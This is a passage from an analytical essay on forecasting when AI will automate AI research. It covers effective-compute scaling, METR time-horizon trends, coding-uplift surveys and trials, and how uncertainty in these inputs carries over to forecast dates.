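### Do equal factors buy equal steps?

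Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires each tenfold increase in effective compute to add about as much ability as the one before. Comparing models to students can't establish this. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the claim that GPT-4 was as smart as a bright high-school student a leap of faith. School levels at best rank the models, and they don't show whether five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would produce a model as able as a researcher or only as able as a second-year university student. Aschenbrenner concedes that GPT-4 was much better than smart high-school students at some tasks and unable to do others.

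A better test compares models that a company trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Within each generation, the ability score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope differed between generations. Converted to the ECI's scale, a tenfold increase in compute added about 10 points for the first generation, 11 for Llama 2 and 7 for Llama 3.1.

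*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ran a similar test with time horizons, using Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. After giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, they found that a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The curves flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly in part because Meta used the same training data for every size of Llama, which left the larger models with too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

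These results support the premise over about four orders of magnitude, for models well below today's best. They don't show that the straight line continues to the level of an AI researcher, and the flattening gives some reason to doubt that it does.

### The forecast two and a half years later

Aschenbrenner's forecast for training compute was roughly right for the first year. By mid-2025, xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude above the predicted line, while several other new models were 0.2 to 0.5 below it. The largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips, compared with about 300,000 on his trend. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a likely explanation.

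The prediction about unhobbling was more accurate. The essay pointed out that models mostly didn't think before answering and suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their mistakes. OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later.

Aschenbrenner's central claim about AI researchers could still come true, because its deadline is the end of 2027. He expected an agent that could work on a problem independently for weeks. If METR's 40-hour horizon from November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about three working months by the end of 2027, which would fit that description. The horizon estimated from tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate was only 2.2 hours in October 2026. If it doubles every five months, it will reach about two working days by the same date.

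### Measuring the gain from algorithms

Companies can count the computing used in a training run, but researchers have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing how much computing two equally able models took to train. To decide that the models are equally able, they need another unit, such as a benchmark score or the ECI.

The definition of effective compute is partly circular, because when a new model is better than its training compute would predict, the researchers attribute the difference to better software. Results from the best models therefore can't refute the claim that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always produces the same gain in ability, since any deviation is counted as a change in software efficiency. The Llama and Qwen comparisons avoid this problem by holding the methods fixed.

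*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows how the calculation works:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the slope within a model family, and b rises as software improves. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. At the average k of 0.168, the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.30 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Using slopes from individual Llama generations, the central estimates of this factor ranged from 4 to 20, and the confidence intervals ran from 1 to 50.

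Other methods give an even wider range, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in estimates collected by Epoch AI. The collection's author gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as a fivefold gain every month gives about 240-million-fold a year.

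This uncertainty has little effect on the extrapolated date as long as the trend continues. The slope used to convert ECI points to effective compute scales both the remaining distance and the yearly growth, so it cancels out. Suppose automation requires 40 more ECI points, and the best models gain 13 a year, as they did in the Rosetta Stone data. With Llama 2's slope, the threshold is 3.6 orders of magnitude away and effective compute grows by 1.2 a year. With Llama 3.1's slope, the threshold is about 6 away and the growth is 2 a year. Both give a wait of about three years, as does dividing 40 by 13.

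Aschenbrenner's forecast has the same property. If algorithms really improved by one order of magnitude a year instead of half of one, the next four years would bring more progress, but the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would also have been larger than Aschenbrenner estimated. A second jump of that size would take about 5.2 years instead of 5.8.

The cancellation stops when training compute departs from its trend. The Rosetta Stone paper estimates that if training compute stopped growing, better software would still add 0.3 units of ability a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. A gain of 40 ECI points is about 1.7 units, so it would take 3.4 to 17 years. Effective compute is most useful for studying a slowdown in compute growth, but forecasts of a slowdown depend on the rate of software progress, which is the least certain component of effective compute.

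### When efficiency depends on scale

The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If so, the lines for old and new methods are parallel on a chart of ability against the logarithm of compute.

Epoch AI describes experiments in which the efficiency gain from a newer design grew with the size of the training run. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. Extending the curves to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although a run of that size is about 100,000 times larger than the largest experiments.

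Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If this is typical, much of measured software progress comes from using a few old discoveries at larger scale rather than from making new ones. Slower growth in training compute would then also slow that progress, even if researchers worked as productively as before. Epoch AI considers the evidence suggestive but weak. Gains from better data may depend less on scale.

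Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used about 3% of its training compute. This apparent gain of more than 30-fold doesn't help a company build a model better than its largest one, so a forecaster who includes distilled models can overestimate how fast the frontier is moving.

### Where the threshold comes from

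A forecast also needs an estimate of how much effective compute would be enough for automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how earlier forecasters based this amount on estimates of the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing needed to train a brain-like system and gave a median of 2050. Epoch AI notes that this median may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

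A later model by Tom Davidson also used the brain to set the requirement, and gave a date of 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Most of that change comes from faster growth in the inputs, since the method for setting the requirement stayed the same.

The AI Futures Project replaced the brain with evidence from current AI. Its model makes the ECI a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute and fixes the line with two conditions. In August 2026, effective compute had to correspond to 161 points, and its growth to 15 points a year. In symbols:

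ECI = 161 + 15 × (orders of magnitude gained since then ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year at that time)

In the model, each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 10 points, which puts a threshold of 191 points three orders of magnitude away. At an illustrative current growth rate of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, reaching it would take two years. If a chip shortage cut growth to one order of magnitude a year, it would take three. The model assumes this linear relationship, so it can't serve as evidence that ability really rises this way.

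The model estimates the effective compute required for an Automated Coder from other units. The December 2025 version extrapolated METR's time horizon to a chosen length and used the effective compute at that point as the requirement. Since August 2026, the model has also used coding uplift, which gets the most weight, and the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so a forecaster who expects the Automated Coder when revenue is ten times today's would put the threshold 15 points above today's level.

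This model uses effective compute to determine how the pace of progress changes, and the other units to determine how much progress is still needed. If the time-horizon threshold is wrong, the effective-compute threshold will also be wrong, even if the forecaster has carefully estimated the supply of chips.

### A slowdown in computing

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, so its growth rate is:

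horizon growth = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The paper then assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, and that companies need ever more of them as ideas become harder to find. In the long run, efficiency grows in proportion to the computing spent on experiments. If that spending grows at the same rate, g, as training compute, then:

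horizon growth = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort adds to progress, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Halving g halves the growth of the horizon, as in the last row of the first table.

If growth in computing slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, the extrapolated date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability is 2033, compared with 2029 if the 2018 to 2025 trend continues. The delay is greater for longer horizons and higher reliability, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

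Horizons have since grown faster than the paper's trend. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon reaches one month in July 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would still delay longer horizons. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a one-year horizon would arrive in February 2029 instead of July 2028, and a 100-year horizon in February 2033 instead of July 2030.

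The most contestable assumption is that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. The paper's appendix also accounts for human researchers and reaches the same result if their number grows about as fast as computing power. But if AI can do the researchers' work, research labour could grow much faster than the supply of chips, a runaway feedback loop that the forecast leaves out.

### Efficiency and task length

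In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the amount of computing and the number of human researchers stayed fixed, the case that this forecast excludes. The paper separates two kinds of progress that a single effective-compute figure combines. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do.

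The distinction matters because many weak researchers can't always replace a strong one. Standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. In the paper's model, if only efficiency improves, progress eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same computing over more tasks. (Here "effective compute" means the computing that runs AI researchers, multiplied by their efficiency, rather than the computing that trains them.)

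Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on fixed tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year, while time horizons have grown about 6.9-fold a year since 2023. Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, and more training compute accounts for the rest.

Acceleration requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to produce more than one doubling of efficiency and more than one doubling of the research output that would be possible with unlimited AI labour. The central estimates are 1.07 and 3.45 doublings, so the efficiency estimate is barely above the threshold. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations use historical and very noisy data. The model also omits limits on compute for training and experiments, which are central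 to the slowdown forecast.

The finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

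Tadepalli's method also converts a time horizon into a share of research work. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones, and that the number of very long tasks falls steadily with length. The central estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people do half of the work today, reducing their share to 1% takes about 4.3 doublings, or 16 months at 3.6 months each. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the same reduction takes more than three years. Both percentages come from the lengths of 96 METR tasks, which may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company.

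## The speed-up of researchers as a unit

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has estimated the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder mainly from coding uplift (how much AI speeds up a leading company's software engineers) rather than from the time horizon.

### Why the AI Futures Project changed units

Lifland and colleagues made the change because of disputes over the time-horizon threshold and superexponential growth. Coding uplift narrows the dispute over the threshold. Kokotajlo's two candidates for the time-horizon threshold were about ten doublings apart, or more than three years. If forecasters disagreed about whether an Automated Coder meant an uplift of 10x or 100x, their thresholds would be only three and a half doublings apart, measured in uplift minus 1. At Kokotajlo's five months per doubling, that is 17 months.

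Uplift's growth may also be closer to exponential. In the group's full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Uplift minus 1 then rises almost exponentially while the Automated Coder is far off, and faster as it gets close. But this is only how the model behaves. METR has time horizons for models going back to 2019, while the trend in uplift comes from too few surveys to test a growth law.

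### A date from three numbers

The simple version of the uplift forecast uses only the present uplift, a doubling time for uplift minus 1, and a threshold. Kokotajlo's medians for these are 2x, five months and 20x, which put the threshold 4.25 doublings away, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Date of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
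| Present uplift | 1.04x | April 2030 |
| Present uplift | 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Present uplift | 4x | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Threshold | 10x | December 2027 |
| Threshold | 32x | September 2028 |

The extrapolated date depends most on the present speed-up, especially when it is close to 1x. The difference between a 1.04x and a 1.2x speed-up moves the date by a year, though programmers would hardly notice it.

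The estimate of the doubling time started from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which average uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both had the impression that growth was slower.

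Exaggeration by the staff wouldn't necessarily change the doubling time. If they always reported twice their true gain, true uplift minus 1 would have risen from 0.125 to 1.5, which is still 12-fold. But if the first answer was accurate and the second should have been 2x, uplift minus 1 rose only fourfold, and the uncorrected doubling time was 3.5 months instead of two.

### Revenue as another anchor

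Lifland and colleagues use revenue as an anchor by extrapolating its past relationship with the ECI and guessing how much annual revenue a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Lifland and colleagues expect this growth to slow soon, and their median estimates of the current rate are five- to sevenfold a year.

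If the threshold were 30 times today's revenue, a figure invented for this example, revenue would reach it in 18 months at tenfold annual growth and in 23 months at sixfold.

Companies publish revenue more readily than evidence about uplift, but revenue can also rise without any gain in AI ability, when a company devotes more of its computing power to customers or increases its profit margins. Measured growth also depends on which companies are included. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share increased, even without faster growth at either company.

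### Controlled trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomize when people may use AI. METR has run two such trials, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) compare in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one.

In the first trial, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is an uplift of about 0.84x. Uplift minus 1 is therefore negative, and doubling it repeatedly can never reach 19, the value for a 20x uplift.

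The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include no effect. These figures correspond to uplifts of 1.22x and 1.04x, which are the source of the low estimates in the August forecast.

Becker and colleagues think these results are too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

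A study can miss most of the uplift if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. All ten would take 80 hours by hand and 42.4 with AI, an uplift of 1.9x. If the developer submits only the first eight, METR measures 1.04x. Becker and colleagues think the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error, but the study may have missed the heaviest users of AI.

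According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), this kind of trial is now unreliable. Many developers run several AI agents at once, so it is hard to say how long any one task took them.

### What "4x more productive" can mean

Surveys are easier to run inside AI companies, but respondents may have different quantities in mind. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week coding, and AI makes coding four times as fast. The same work now takes 25 hours, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast overall.

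The researcher might spend the 15 hours saved on building data dashboards that would have taken 60 hours by hand. Without AI, everything done that week would have taken 100 hours, which is 2.5 times as long. But if an hour of building dashboards by hand is worth a tenth as much as an hour of doing the original tasks by hand, the value of the week's work rises by only 15%. This researcher could truthfully report an uplift of 4x on the dashboards, 2.5x on the whole week's work, 1.6x on the original tasks or 1.15x in value.

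METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported a 3x speed-up, while three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. For two of these, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them. METR prefers to measure value because it is closer to what employees contribute to AI progress.

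Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents reported gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trials, gave lower answers than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

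The same respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The first two answers imply that uplift minus 1 doubled about every seven months. If that continued, uplift would reach 20x in August 2028. The expected rise to 2.5x implies a doubling time of 20 months, which would delay 20x until 2033. Most of these people don't work at leading AI companies, but the example shows how much a date can depend on one more survey answer.

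Anthropic's surveys have further weaknesses. Those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey results cited in the report were little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

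### Coding, research and overall progress

A company that reports a "2x speed-up" could be referring to its coding, all of its researchers' work, or its progress in AI. Kwa (2026) connects these quantities, starting from Anthropic's report that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

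Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, then gives:

research output = (amount of code)^0.5 × (amount of other work)^0.5

Eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This result changes little if code and other work are better or worse substitutes than the formula assumes. If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for other work.

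Coding uplift is far less certain than the rise in research output. Across assumptions under which research output rises by 2.75x to 2.91x, coding uplift ranges from 4.8x to 23x. If the upper estimate is right, Anthropic had already passed Kokotajlo's 20x threshold in spring 2026, while it still employed human engineers.

Part of the extra code is probably padding. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is imprecise. Correcting for this lowers the range for coding uplift to about 3x–9x. At five months per doubling, the two ends still give dates ten months apart. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift of researchers' work as a whole is about 2.5x. Kwa considers the amount of code a better starting point for estimating this than coding uplift, which is a serious objection to the unit the AI Futures Project chose.

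Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate by Greenblatt that the pace of AI R&D rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55. Combining it with the square-root rule gives:

| Coding uplift | Researcher uplift | Pace of AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2x | 1.5x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2x |
| 20x | 4.5x | 2.3x |

The table assumes that AI helps only with coding and that the supply of computing power stays on its usual path. Under those assumptions, a company could reach the coding threshold while its research was only a little more than twice as fast as before.

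### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on the AECI.

If only the algorithmic part of effective compute grows faster, its pace has to more than double for overall progress to double:

speed-up of algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ (algorithms' usual share of progress)

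Algorithms have to improve three times as fast if they usually supply half of the growth in effective compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Cotra likewise estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which the two are equally important:

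pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its usual path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so between four- and ninefold.

Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster. Suppose a normal year of progress makes further advances require 30% more labour, and the company hires enough people to supply it. A year at triple speed would raise the labour requirement to 1.3³, or about 2.2, times its starting level, while hiring would still increase the supply only 1.3 times. AI would have to provide the remaining factor of 1.7, raising the required uplift from sixfold to about tenfold. These numbers are invented, but Cotra's estimate after allowing for the effect is also about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

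Cotra's tenfold uplift means each researcher experiences ten working days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less because they would have to coordinate. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring.

The conversion from algorithms to labour is very sensitive to labour's exponent. With Greenblatt's 0.55 instead of 0.5, the 4- to 9-fold range becomes 3.5- to 7.4-fold. If experiments mattered much more than labour and the exponent were 0.3, the range would be 10- to 39-fold. Kwa's calculation gives only 3.5x for a doubling, mainly because it applies the doubling directly to R&D without first separating algorithms from training compute.

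Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate agrees well with reports from Anthropic's employees, who said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agreement adds little support for the estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the employees' figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and that METR treated it as very loose evidence. People in METR's first trial thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, and the employees may have been thinking of tasks they would never have done by hand.

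### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic could also have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

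The 80% is a subjective estimate. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Outsiders can't check how METR weighed such accounts, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. The company told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The withheld details can matter. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below 2x, but METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97x.

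In their November update, Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's estimates as a 1.7-fold speed-up of AI progress due to AI. A pace of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. The table shows METR's plausible range for the overall pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the old one, after Cotra's first two conversions, with algorithms supplying between half and two-thirds of normal progress and no allowance for ideas running out.

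| Overall pace | Pace due to AI, at 80% | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.4x to 1.5x | 1.8x to 2.2x |
| 1.9x | 1.7x | 2.1x to 2.4x | 4.3x to 6x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 3.4x to 4.2x | 12x to 18x |

Each conversion increases the uncertainty. Going from 1.8x to 18x takes more than four doublings of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo expected about that many doublings of coding uplift minus 1 between August 2026 and the arrival of the Automated Coder.

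## From an uncertain doubling time to an uncertain date

Whatever the unit, a forecaster has to convert uncertainty about the current value, the growth rate and the threshold into uncertainty about the date. Time horizons are a useful example because METR has published error estimates for them.

### How errors carry over

Under exponential growth, the wait until the threshold is reached is D × n, where D is the doubling time and n is the number of doublings still needed. The wait is proportional to D, so if doublings take 20% longer than the forecaster thinks, the wait is also 20% longer. An error in the present horizon or the threshold changes n. Halving the horizon or doubling the threshold adds one doubling, which adds D months to the wait however far away the threshold is.

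Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If each doubling took twice as long, the date would slip by 4.8 years, whereas if o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by only 0.6 years.

That comparison assumes that both inputs are wrong by a factor of two. With eight doublings to go, a 12.5% error in the doubling time shifts the date as much as a twofold error in the horizon. The equivalent error rises to 50% when only two doublings remain, so the threshold matters relatively more as AI approaches it.

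The table shows the formula's results for a threshold of 2,000 hours, starting from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and from each end of that estimate's 95% confidence interval.

| Present horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | 31 months | 60 months |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months |

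The errors also multiply each other, so uncertainty about the horizon moves the date by about 13 months at the faster pace and by more than two years at the slower one.

### A range instead of a date

A forecaster can replace each single number with a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution suits the doubling time D because it is never negative and treats errors as ratios. If the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that D lies between 3.6 and 7 months, the median is 5 months, and D is as likely to be more than 1.4 times the median as to be less than the median divided by 1.4.

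The threshold has its own lognormal distribution, with a median of 2,000 hours and an 80% range from 500 to 8,000 hours, or from three months to four years of work. That range extends two doublings on either side of the median. The present horizon stays at 12 hours.

| Uncertain input | 10% chance of a shorter wait than | Median wait | 10% chance of a longer wait than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time only | 27 months | 37 months | 52 months |
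| Threshold only | 27 months | 37 months | 47 months |
| Both | 23 months | 37 months | 56 months |

Counting from early March 2026, the last row gives a median of March 2029 and an 80% range from February 2028 to October 2030. Adding the threshold's uncertainty widens the range only moderately, because the doubling time and the threshold are assumed to be independent and so are seldom both at the same extreme. If the work AI is slowest to learn also demands the longest horizon, a long doubling time and a high threshold will tend to occur together, and the range should be wider.

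The range extends 13 months before the median and 19 months after it. The 95% range, from 18 to 69 months, is even more lopsided. Halving the doubling time shortens the wait by 50%, while doubling it lengthens the wait by 100%, so when the two errors are equally likely, the possible delay is larger than the possible speedup.

The late tail can be much heavier if growth might almost stop. Let r be the number of doublings per month. The wait for n doublings is then n ÷ r months, which exceeds t when r is below n ÷ t. If values of r close to zero are reasonably likely, the probability of waiting longer than t months is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ t when t is large. Doubling t then only halves the probability, and the average wait is infinite. Li and colleagues derive a tail of this shape for their research feedback loop when the loop may be barely strong enough to cause runaway growth. The median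 remains finite, which is a good reason to report it instead of the average.

In their model, the forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the date approaches. Improvements arrive at random, each typically sooner than the last, so waiting for the next few always takes up most of the remaining time. If the likely range is half to twice the expected wait with two years to go, it is still half to twice the expected wait with two months to go, even for an observer who knows every parameter.

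### METR's resampling

METR estimates its sampling error with a bootstrap, which treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data it might have collected. A computer draws groups of related tasks at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each group and attempts at each task. It refits the curves and records the resulting horizons and trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times, and 95% of the doubling times fell between 166 and 240 days. Over eight doublings, the difference between 166 and 240 days adds up to 1.6 years.

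The intervals for single models are far wider. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, a gap of 3.5 doublings. Kwa writes in a note for METR that the error used to be about a factor of two in each direction and grew as models began to solve most of the tasks.

A few long tasks can determine a leading model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions about timelines from just 14 samples. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours. But the model's estimated 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the fitted curve down.

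METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that even failures on easy tasks can change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the change only turned failures into successes. Occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length. Without them, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

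Other defensible choices also lower the estimate for Opus 4.6. Giving every model's curve the same steepness, which best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, puts its horizon at just over 8 hours. Using only tasks that METR has never published puts it at 7 hours 11 minutes. METR doesn't take this as evidence that the model had memorised the public tasks, because the drop comes almost entirely from leaving out a handful of research-engineering tasks that suit it unusually well. All these estimates lie within the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

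### Why the slope is better known than the levels

The trend's slope is more certain than the individual models' horizons because many of the errors in those horizons are shared. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would stay the same. The length of the record also limits the effect of errors at either end. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2 and o3, so misjudging one of those two horizons by a factor of two changes the number of doublings by only about a twelfth.

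Neither protection works well against an error that affects only the newest models. METR found that 80% of individual people's times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of staff estimates were within a factor of four. In data this noisy, METR has tended to overestimate the lengths of the tasks recorded as longest. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The correction would have made little difference to the horizons of leading models before Opus 4.5.

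Lowering the last model's time horizon lengthens the estimated doubling time, especially when the series covers few doublings. Suppose a forecaster calculates the doubling time from the first and last models in a series. Lowering the last horizon by 30% removes about half a doubling. This makes the doubling time 7% longer if the series originally covered eight doublings, and 35% longer if it covered two.

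ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis supports METR's greater confidence in the slope than in the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in the reanalysis. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and including the uncertainty in human task times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.

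For the wait from 12 to 2,000 hours, however, uncertainty about the present horizon shifts the date more than uncertainty about the doubling time. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by less than three months. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months. The date is more sensitive to the doubling time, but forecasters know the present horizon so much less precisely that it can still add more error.

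### What a narrow interval leaves out

Kwa and colleagues' 80% range for when models will reach a one-month horizon is about two years wide and centred on mid-2029. They calculated this range by resampling tasks, attempts and models, adding random noise to the human times and varying the settings of the fit. The range leaves out most of their uncertainty, which was about whether the trend would change and whether the tasks resembled real work.

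The choice of fitting window alone can move a date by more than two years. METR's doubling time is 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, going from 12 to 2,000 hours would take 48, 32 or 22 months. The 2025 interval of 166 to 240 days contains only the first of these doubling times. It was a good estimate of the average pace since 2019, but a forecaster needs the pace of the next seven doublings.

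A recent window may describe the current pace better, but it contains fewer models. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, they found a doubling time of about three months and considered it too fragile to extrapolate. They created the very short tasks in their set to measure older models and extend the trend back to 2019. That made the slope more precise, but it also meant averaging over a period when progress may have been slower.

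Resampling can't reveal a wrong growth law, because it fits the same kind of curve to every resample. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable growth models on the revised data. They predict the observations about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the trend doesn't settle where growth will stop. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data produce very different estimated ceilings.

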